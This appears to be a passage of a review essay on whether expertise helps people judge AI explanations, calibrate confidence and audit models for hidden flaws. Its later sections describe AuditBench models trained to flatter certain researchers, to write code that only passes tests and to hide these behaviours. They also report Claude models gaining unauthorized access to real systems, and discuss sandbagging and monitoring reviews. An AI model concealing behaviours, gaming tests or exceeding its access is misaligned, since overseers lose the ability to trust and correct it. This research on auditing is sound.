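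Researchers can also study expertise by changing the material instead of the people. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people explanations of how a network classified handwritten numerals. Some were the numerals used in English, and others were from Kannada, a language of southern India. Unfamiliar numerals changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they thought the system was. This is evidence that familiarity affects how people respond to explanations, but time and opinions don't show whether it makes them better at judging the model.

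*Explanations considered harmful* provides weaker support for the idea that bad explanations do most harm to people who know least. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in AI, with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. One puzzle asked which word didn't belong. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Although participants could have checked the logic themselves, they did much worse when a right answer came with a misleading explanation, so their technical training was not enough to protect them.

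Cabitza and colleagues also report that misleading explanations harmed low performers more than high performers (p = .04). However, they defined these groups as the bottom and top quarters by accuracy in the experiment itself, so participants fooled by the explanations were more likely to be classed as low performers. A separate test of ability beforehand, like the one for bird-watchers, would have avoided this problem.

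Bad explanations may also teach people false cues. In Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues' *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. With a model's help, those who saw correct explanations were right 92.5% of the time, and those who saw wrong ones 86.0%. When participants later described each style in their own words, those who had read wrong explanations were less accurate than those who had seen only the model's answers. On new buildings, without help, the group that had read wrong explanations scored 63.3% and the group that had read correct ones 72.5%, but this difference was not significant. The study didn't compare experts with laypeople, but it suggests that beginners who learn a subject from a model may pick up the same false cues they would later need to recognize in its explanations.

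*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* objects that the studies of birds, buildings and puzzles measured how well people did with a model's help, not how well they understood the model. A wrong explanation might only have made people trust the model less. To remove subject knowledge altogether, the paper had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial graphs. A highlighted region was meant to show which part of the graph had determined the classification, and its overlap with the true region ranged from 55% to 100%. Participants did 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

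People predicted less accurately when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. But even with perfect explanations, only some of them did much better than chance, and some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. So a correct explanation is not enough for many people who have nothing else to rely on. The experiment doesn't show how much subject knowledge would have helped, because the task had no subject matter.

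### Doctors predicting a model's features

These studies mostly concern answers and the explanations that come with them. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) had doctors make predictions about a model's internals. They studied a system that searches medical texts for passages relevant to a question. An encoder turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, and the system ranks the passages by how similar their numbers are to the question's. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these numbers and used a language model to describe the autoencoder's features, which the paper also calls neurons.

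Five clinicians read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage of text, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on the passage. Half of the features were active. The clinicians' average ratings were correct for 27 of the 30 passages. The AUROC was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen active case would have a higher average rating than a randomly chosen inactive one about 92% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

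This is a good result for forward simulation, though with only 30 passages the true accuracy could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. Averaging also cancels some individual mistakes, so a typical clinician working alone was probably less accurate than the group.

Without a lay group, nobody can tell how much medical knowledge contributed. One feature is described as responding to texts about bone tissue and bone cells, and most adults could recognize a passage about bones. But a feature for kidney stones is strongly active on a passage that begins with "urolithiasis", the medical term for them, and a layperson who doesn't know the word might predict that the feature is inactive. A lay group would show how common such cases are, and a lay group with a medical dictionary would show whether the cases require more than vocabulary.

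The choice of features limits the result further. Bouchacourt and Brison picked the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so they tested the clinicians on features whose descriptions already worked well for a language model. Across a broader set of features, the language model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the actual activity. Either many of the other descriptions were less useful or this fairly small model was a poor judge of them. Medical knowledge might matter most for features with vague or partly wrong descriptions, which the clinicians didn't see.

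### Combining the two kinds of knowledge

The same paper describes a fault in the search system that features can reveal, though predicting when a feature is active doesn't show that the system is faulty. Someone asked which laboratory tests newborn babies need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth, although the passage never mentioned children, and ranked a passage that contained the answer twenty-third. Features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance favoured the acne passage because it used those words repeatedly. A feature for infant health favoured the right passage, but the other three outweighed it.

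A doctor would see at once that the patient's age matters more than the word "laboratory". But the doctor would also have to know how features add up to a ranking, and check whether the pattern holds for other questions, before concluding that the system gives too little weight to age. The four features accounted for only 53% of the acne passage's similarity score and 35% of the other passage's, so much of the ranking had other causes. An interpretability researcher would probably think to ask about the rest, but might not notice that the acne passage was about the wrong patients. The researchers who built the system did this analysis themselves and did not test whether clinicians could do it.

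Subject knowledge is enough to check a model's answer if the person trusts their own judgement, but checking the model's reasons probably requires knowledge of both the subject and how models work. The clinicians in the randomized trial knew medicine but gained little from heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, and the dermatologists had to adjust the model's estimates before they could see its unusual weighting. However, one person may not need both kinds of knowledge. A doctor could work with an interpretability researcher, or someone could tell the doctor in a sentence that a highlighted bone may mean the model is relying on bone density.

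None of these studies compares people who have both kinds of knowledge with people who have only one. A suitable experiment would recruit clinicians and laypeople, teach half of each group how models come to rely on irrelevant features, and show everyone the same biased model. The cases should include some that the model diagnosed correctly for a bad reason, since participants can't detect the fault in those by checking the answer. Participants would then predict whether the model would be right about the next patient.

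If the training helped clinicians more than laypeople, this would be evidence that the two kinds of knowledge work better together. But the experiment would have to be large. The trial with 457 clinicians measured the effect of heat maps to within about five percentage points. An experiment that divided the same number of people into four equal groups would measure the difference between the training's effects on clinicians and laypeople to within only about ten points. Matching the trial's precision would take roughly four times as many participants, about half of them clinicians.

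## What training does to confidence

Training can change people's confidence as well as their accuracy, and the two don't always change together. Suppose two readers each interpret 100 features of a model, and each gets 60 right. Asked how likely each interpretation is to be correct, the first always says 60% and the second always says 90%. They are equally accurate, but only the first is calibrated.

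This difference matters to anyone who relies on the readers' interpretations. Suppose a team retests every interpretation that its reader gives less than an 80% chance of being right. The team will retest all of the first reader's interpretations and find the 40 mistakes, but it will retest none of the second reader's, so all 40 of that reader's mistakes will go into its later work.

The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, quantifies this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer is 1 and a wrong one is 0. Lower scores are better.

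First reader: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Second reader: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

Someone who said 50% every time would give no information and score 0.25. The second reader's probabilities score worse than that, even though this reader's interpretations are as good as the first reader's.

The first reader is calibrated, like the forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every morning, but gives no indication of which 40 interpretations are wrong. Suppose a third reader says 80% for half of the features and 40% for the rest, and is right that often in each half. This reader also gets 60 right but has a Brier score of 0.20. Psychologists use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Training might improve accuracy, calibration or sensitivity without improving the other two.

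### Data scientists and two standard tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) made an early close study of how practitioners use explanations, *Interpreting Interpretability*. They observed 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, and gave each a dataset, a model and one of two popular tools, InterpretML or SHAP. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. InterpretML was used with a model that adds up a separate score for each item of information, such as age, so a chart can show exactly what each item contributes. SHAP estimates how much each item contributed to the predictions of a more complex model. Neither tool shows the activations of a neural network, but both produce charts that people have to interpret.

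The researchers had planted four faults in the data.

| Planted fault | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of the high earners was changed to 38, the average, so predicted income jumped at that age | 4 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 |
| Education appeared twice, in two different forms | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |

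On average, each person noticed only one of the four problems, even though the researchers asked about each affected item and gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. People did better when the question pointed to the problem. Ten of the 11 raised the issue when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified cases were not enough to show how to improve the model.

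Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One noticed the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important items looked the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no more likely to express suspicions and no less willing to put the model into use. Only 18.3% of all participants rated the model's readiness low. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% accurately described what the score on the axis meant, and about half misunderstood it completely.

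Experience helped somewhat. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately, had less confidence in the explanations and the model, and were less willing to use the model. Kaur and colleagues call the links between experience and confidence strong, but the correlations were only −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, so experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in those ratings. One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

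In the survey, people who said they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (r = 0.49), and those who used InterpretML were more accurate and more confident than those who used SHAP. But the survey measured accuracy with four multiple-choice questions, such as which item was the third most important. Someone can answer these correctly by reading labels in order, without knowing what the score means. The survey also doesn't show how well calibrated anyone was, because confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 can't be compared directly with the percentage of right answers.

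### Three robots that acted alike

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people, recruited online, who said they had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers.

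The robots took the same steps and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced each step ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels. Participants ranked the robots on how intelligent, friendly and understandable they were, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

Overall, people most liked the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its steps, but ranked it as more intelligent. People without an AI background had no clear favourite for intelligence. On everything else, they preferred the announcing robot to the one with numbers. The odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were about twice as high among the AI students as among people without an AI background.

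Participants' comments help explain this. Many of the AI students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work and thought they could use them to diagnose failures, often without knowing what the numbers meant. Some people in the other group thought anything so hard to understand must be intelligent. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the AI students had more.

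The study measured perceptions rather than accuracy. Participants didn't have to predict a robot's next step, and they couldn't give two robots the same rank, although all three were equally good at the task. It is also debatable whether the students' faith was unwarranted. The numbers were Q-values, estimates of how good each available step was, and the robot always took the step with the highest value. They didn't show why a step was good, but someone who worked out what they meant, as a few students did, could have used them to predict the robot's behaviour.

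The popular robot's reasons, by contrast, came from a program designed to produce plausible accounts of what a person might have been thinking in the robot's place. They didn't describe how the robot chose its steps, so the most popular explanation was plausible but inaccurate, as sceptics about expertise would expect. A test in which both groups predicted the next step would have shown whether the AI students could get anything useful from the numbers.

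### Whether more critical readers are more accurate

The AI students were impressed by numbers, but more recent studies generally find that people with machine-learning experience are more critical. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), beginners gave explanations the highest ratings and experts gave the lowest. For one system, the gap was 0.65 points on a five-point scale. The experts' ratings also varied more, especially for trustworthiness and usefulness.

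In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), 10 novices and 10 experts used explanations in a program for building models without writing code. The novices were more satisfied, while the experts complained that the explanations lacked detail and were incomplete. With so few people, the difference in satisfaction could easily be chance (p = .082). At least 80% of participants completed each task, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups' success.

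In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analyzed ratings that 206 people gave to 30 counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a model to give another answer. A program grouped the raters by their patterns of ratings, and experience with machine learning differed between the groups (p = .03). The researchers take this as a sign that people with such experience judge models more critically, but the test shows only that experience was related to how people rated, not who was stricter. The researchers tested six background characteristics, and the chance that at least one would produce such a result by luck is about one in six.

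None of these studies shows whether the stricter ratings were more accurate. In a hypothetical test, three readers each judge 50 sound explanations and 50 faulty ones.

| Reader | Sound explanations accepted | Faulty explanations accepted | Right judgements, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 | 35 | 60 |
| Strict | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Discerning | 45 | 15 | 80 |

The strict reader rejects twice as many explanations as the lenient one but is right no more often. The strict and discerning readers both reject 40, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by recording only how favourable they were. Researchers also need to know which explanations are faulty. The same applies when interpretability researchers rate features they have found with their own methods.

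Kaur and colleagues' survey comes closer to such a test. The more experienced participants read the charts better and doubted the model more, and their doubt was justified because the model was trained on the faulty data. However, no one judged a sound model for comparison, so the results don't show whether these participants had noticed the faults or would have distrusted any model.

There is slightly better evidence that knowing the subject helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' study of entrance-exam problems, some people saw the model's answer without an explanation. Among them, those who said they knew the solution accepted 29% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The first group was right 80% of the time overall, so it must have accepted more than 80% of the right answers, which means it wasn't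 just rejecting more answers of both kinds. However, these percentages may be based on few judgements.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't rely on users' ratings without also using objective measures. Its participants had no expertise in machine learning or in the subject of the task. The paper notes some earlier evidence that subject experts' ratings are more informative, but calls for more research to confirm this.

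### AI literacy and self-assessment

Two studies of other tasks suggest that people who know more about AI may also overrate themselves more. Neither involved model internals.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) asked 246 people in the US to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They then rated their own knowledge of AI. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (r = 0.21), although they scored no better (r = −0.06).

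This relationship is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. It also applies to only one part of the questionnaire, as the other two, on critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had no significant relation to overestimation. Participants weren't very good at telling which of their answers were right. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. People who claimed to know more about AI were no better at this.

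In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 American adults to judge whether short, silent videos of everyday scenes were made by AI. Each person saw 18 videos, half of them AI-generated. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who rated their AI literacy higher did better, but they were also more overconfident about their scores, their rank compared with other people and their answers on individual videos.

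These results fit the worry that learning about AI increases people's confidence more than their skill, but they don't show that it does. Neither study trained anyone, and both relied on people's ratings of their own literacy. Someone with a high opinion of themselves will probably claim both more knowledge and a better score, which would produce the same correlation even if knowledge had no effect on confidence. The problem is worse in the video study, where the literacy questions focused on detecting AI-generated material and so came close to asking people how good they were at the task. Ehsan and colleagues gave participants a knowledge test rather than relying on self-ratings alone.

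The video study also shows why average confidence can mislead. Participants' average certainty was 63.7%, almost the same as their accuracy. But the quarter with the lowest scores got 45% right and were 62% certain, while the quarter with the highest scores got 82% right and were 67% certain. Some of the lowest scorers were probably not bad judges who overrated themselves, but unlucky ones who had no way of knowing they should be less confident. With only 18 videos, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14.

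### What might correct overconfidence

The training with the best evidence is practice in which people see the correct answers. In the Czech experiment on AI-written text, feedback brought confidence and accuracy closer together by improving accuracy. Feedback can also do this by reducing confidence. Xue and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback on performance made people less confident but no more accurate. Reducing confidence would still help the team that relies on the second reader in the example at the start of this section.

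Offering people money to judge their scores accurately seems to do little to reduce overconfidence. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people a bonus for accurate estimates. People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, and people who worked alone by 3.9. The overestimate was 3.5 in the first experiment, which offered no bonus. The bonus was only 50 pence, so a larger one might have worked better.

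Participants in the first experiment rated their confidence after every question but still overestimated their total scores. Readers who write down probabilities for their predictions can discover that they are overconfident, but only if they later learn the right answers.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested metacognitive feedback, which is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. The 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who received the feedback along with AI assistance underestimated their scores by an average of 0.60 questions, compared with 0.53 for those who used AI without the feedback. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 questions, so a large effect on the average error is unlikely. The feedback also didn't detectably improve people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.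 Because both groups underestimated their scores on average, the study is a poor test of whether the feedback reduces overconfidence.

Changing the explanation may help more than training. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations of an AI agent's behaviour to work out the agent's goal. More confident answers were more likely to be right with one type of explanation, but less likely with another. If this holds for model internals, someone who is well calibrated with one tool may not be with another.

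Koch's review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were right. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards an AI system's stated confidence, and real-time feedback only partly prevented this. There is also some evidence that people judge their own abilities better when an explanation shows how the model's reasoning differs from theirs. Koch therefore recommends asking people for a prediction before they see the AI's reasoning, but presents no experiment on whether this improves calibration. Kaur and colleagues similarly recommend tools that encourage people to reason more slowly, but did not test one.

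People who read model internals could check their own calibration with fairly little work. They would write down how likely each interpretation is to be right, test it on new inputs, and compare their probabilities with the results. If a reader says 90% and is right 60% of the time, testing about 20 features gives an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. If the reader says 70% and is still right 60% of the time, it takes about 190 features, or roughly a week's work at the pace of the people who studied tree branches and bodies of water.

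## Training auditors to catch misaligned behaviour

Someone who interprets single features can check hundreds of their judgements in a few weeks, but an alignment auditor judges a whole model and may never find out whether the judgement was right. Other people will investigate if the auditor reports that a model is hiding something, but they have little reason to re-examine a model that the auditor has cleared. A flaw the auditor missed can therefore stay hidden, just as a lie can when a police officer believes it.

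### Why real audits teach slowly

Serious hidden flaws are probably rare, though nobody knows how rare. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has one. The share of an auditor's alarms that are right is then

share of alarms that are right = (h × 0.01) / (h × 0.01 + f × 0.99)

where h is the hit rate, the share of flawed models on which the auditor raises an alarm, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models on which the auditor does the same. The table shows what two auditors could expect from 1,000 models, of which 10 are flawed.

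| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Flawed models caught | 8 | 9 |
| Sound models wrongly flagged | 99 | about 50 |
| Alarms that are right | 7.5% | 15% |
| All verdicts that are right | 90% | 95% |

The second auditor misses half as many flaws and raises half as many false alarms as the first, but about 85% of their alarms are still false. On average, only one in a hundred audits for either auditor involves a flawed model, so an auditor who does one audit a week sees a flawed model about once every two years.

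Judging auditors by how often their verdicts are right would make things worse. Someone who said every model was sound would be right 99% of the time, more often than either auditor in the table. Auditors also hear about their false alarms, because somebody investigates those, but seldom about their misses, which makes auditing what Hogarth would call a wicked learning environment. With experience, auditors will probably raise fewer alarms, whether or not that makes them more accurate.

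Finding out which auditors are good would also take too long. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an auditor who catches 90% of flawed models from one who catches 80%, a researcher would have to test each auditor on about 200 flawed models. If 1 model in 100 is flawed, each auditor would have to do about 20,000 audits.

It can take a long time to discover that misaligned behaviour was missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems, all during cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and Claude was online.

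Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts from models that had also been online. Staff noticed this set in August while gathering material for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed such signs. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

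These figures count transcripts, not models, so they don't measure how many models are flawed. Even after the first scan, there was only one known incident per 2.3 million transcripts, so a person reading them at random would almost certainly never see one. The review may also have missed a fifth incident.

### Practice on implanted flaws

Implanted behaviours avoid both problems. Trainers know the right answer and can give it to trainees as soon as they commit to a verdict. Immediate feedback helped people recognize AI-written text within 17 trials, though an audit takes much longer than reading two short passages. Trainers can also choose how many of the practice models are flawed. If half are, comparing two auditors takes about 400 audits each instead of 20,000.

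Researchers first used implanted flaws to compare tools, not to train people. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained 12 flaws into a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each flaw made a particular trigger produce a particular wrong label. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which could make the network answer "cicada".

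The researchers implanted the flaws by altering a small share of the training images, 1 in 3,000 for each pasted picture. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an accuracy test would have revealed little sign of the flaws. The pasted pictures produced the wrong label at least 92% of the time, and the everyday objects did so 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers tested nine tools that make or find pictures likely to produce a chosen label. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each flaw, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, they were right about 49% of the time. None of the tools reliably helped them recognize the visual styles.

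Pictures of what activates individual neurons inside the network were less helpful than pictures of what activates the output for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through many neurons at once, and that pictures for several neurons include a lot that is unrelated to the trigger. They also tested 16 heat-map methods on photographs that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than an edge detector did.

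The participants had no training, and their only part in the investigation was to recognize a trigger in a list. The survey therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the tools but very little about how well a practised auditor would do.

A competition the following year came closer to a real audit. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. In the first, entrants produced pictures or captions to help crowdworkers identify the original 12 flaws, and one team beat the 49% record. In the second, entrants themselves had to name four secret triggers, using any method but without a list of options.

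The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries were right about all four, two about three, and one about only the spoon. The entrants, who had built interpretability tools, got 15 of 20 answers right on a task where blind guessing would almost never succeed.

This is encouraging, but the entrants had advantages that an auditor of a real model would lack. They knew that there were four flaws to find and, apparently, which wrong label each one produced. One of the two most successful entries also compared the flawed network with a normal network trained on the same kind of photographs, and looked for concepts that affected only the flawed one. Auditors of real models seldom have a normal version to compare against. The comparison can run automatically, so the entry may have succeeded more because of its method than because of anyone's skill at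 reading the results. No laypeople entered with the same tools, so we can't tell from the competition which mattered more.

### An AI investigator with thirteen sets of tools

In February 2026, AuditBench extended this approach to language models. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version withholds information when users might harm animals. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. When a third can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that only produces the answers the tests expect.

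The researchers implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, either with conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the strongest models now available. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times in each condition.

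Several of the tools use a language model's ability to continue any text. The agent can write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue outside a conversation. In the "assisted" versions, a second language model writes a wide range of prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
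|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Five others read or changed its activations, and they helped in just one of the four training conditions. When the researchers had implanted behaviours with documents and used the weaker concealment training, these five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With conversations and the weaker training, they changed success by less than one percentage point. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Averaged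 over the four conditions, the gains and losses roughly cancel out, so an agent that didn't know how its target was trained would have gained almost nothing from these tools.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped a lot with models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. In the easiest training condition, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which features were active. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the bias then showed in the model's answers. But the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with the assisted tool for continuing text, and in 15 of 16 with the one for starting answers, and neither tool uses the internals.

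The tool had filtered the features for the agent. A person who saw them might have noticed more or been misled in the same ways.

AuditBench would also need changes before it could be reused to train or test auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues published its list of 14 behaviours, and an auditor may submit ten guesses, so someone who picked ten behaviours from the list at random would succeed 71% of the time, well above the best tool's 58%. Trainees would need behaviours they had never read about, and a test for them should allow fewer guesses.

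### Why useful tools failed to help

In separate tests, some tools produced evidence that clearly pointed to the hidden behaviour, but the agent didn't always do better when it had those tools. Sheshadri and colleagues offer three reasons for this, and training would probably affect each one differently.

In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text continuation, the agent never tried it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. People can avoid this mistake by following a checklist, and the assisted tools solved much of the problem without the agent having to learn anything. If human auditors also neglect their tools, a better procedure will probably help them sooner than experience will.

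The agent also had trouble telling useful evidence from misleading evidence. When the researchers shifted a model's activations towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The Petri summaries caused a similar problem. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that only chatted, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. They missed behaviours that they would normally have found.

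Auditors could learn from a single sentence that a model under honesty steering often confesses to things it hasn't done. Judging how much weight to give a particular confession is harder, and would take feedback on many true and false ones. Trainers can give this feedback using models with implanted behaviours, because they know which confessions are true.

Even with good evidence, the agent sometimes failed to come up with the right hypothesis. For the model that wrote code just to pass the tests, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for this behaviour. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

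Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of it. Khan and colleagues found nearly the opposite when their agents explained parts of small networks, but those agents were given the part to explain, while an auditor has to consider everything that could be wrong with a model.

Experience seems most likely to help here. Klein's fire commanders recognized a type of fire because they had seen others like it, and an auditor who had once caught a model cheating on its tests would probably think of cheating on seeing a feature for test formats. But that auditor might be no better at spotting an entirely new kind of flaw. To learn whether training does more than teach people to recognize known flaws, researchers would have to test them on behaviours unlike those they practised on.

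AuditBench didn't test people, so all of this is conjecture. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier exercises with human teams who didn't know what they were looking for. In one, three of four teams discovered a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its scoring. In the other, teams that could study only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The first result shows that people can succeed at such an audit, but four teams are too few to show which kinds of background or practice helped.

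Human teams also can't be tested on the same model again once they have heard the answer. A training course would therefore need a steady supply of new models, and trainees would have to keep the answers for the old ones secret.

Neither AuditBench nor the image-network benchmark compares trained auditors with untrained ones. Researchers could do so with a fairly small experiment. They would give beginners practice audits, tell a random half the right answers afterwards, and then test everyone on models with unfamiliar behaviours. If feedback raised success from 35.5% to 58%, as much as the best tool did for the agent, about 75 test audits per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need somewhat more audits if each person did several, because one person's results tend to be similar.

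### Whether the skill carries over to natural flaws

An auditor who becomes good at finding implanted behaviours may still miss flaws that arise by accident, because implanted flaws are probably easier to find. Casper and colleagues point out that implanting usually creates a very strong link between the trigger and the response. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely.

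The results suggest that skill may not carry over from one kind of implanted flaw to another. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time when the behaviour came from documents and the concealment training was weaker, but only 22.2% when the behaviour came from conversations and the concealment training was stronger. In that hardest condition, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. Someone who practised only on the easiest models could therefore come to rely on tools that are useless or harmful on the hardest ones. Nobody knows whether real flaws are more like those in the easiest models or the hardest.

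Auditors could also learn the wrong expectations from practice. If half of the practice models are flawed, 89% of the first auditor's alarms will be right, compared with 7.5% when 1 model in 100 is flawed. After moving to real models, the auditor may be just as good at spotting flaws but will be badly overconfident in their alarms.

All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. An auditor trained on it would learn to expect a hidden behaviour in every model. A training course would also need models without hidden behaviours, including some that look suspicious, and would have to score false alarms as well as correct detections.

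Even the answers used for scoring can be wrong, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the oddities that Llama already had. An auditor may report a real problem that they didn't implant and have it marked as a mistake. This adds a little noise to a comparison of tools, but it gives trainees false feedback and would discourage the discoveries that matter most in a real audit.

These problems make implanted behaviours an imperfect substitute for real ones, but practising on them can still help. Trainers can vary how they implant the flaws, keep one method back for the final test, and see how far scores fall on it. They can also use natural flaws that have already been found, for example by mixing the transcripts of Anthropic's four incidents into a large set of ordinary transcripts for trainees to search. Four cases are too few to measure anyone's skill, but they might show whether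 people who do well on implanted flaws fail completely on real ones.

### What auditors are allowed to see

Experts can't find a flaw without evidence of it, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show how much reviewers' access to evidence can vary. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had unredacted drafts, written answers to their questions and interviews with staff. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted that review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all of their conclusions.

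Anthropic argued in its report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably true as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Equally skilled reviewers who saw only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

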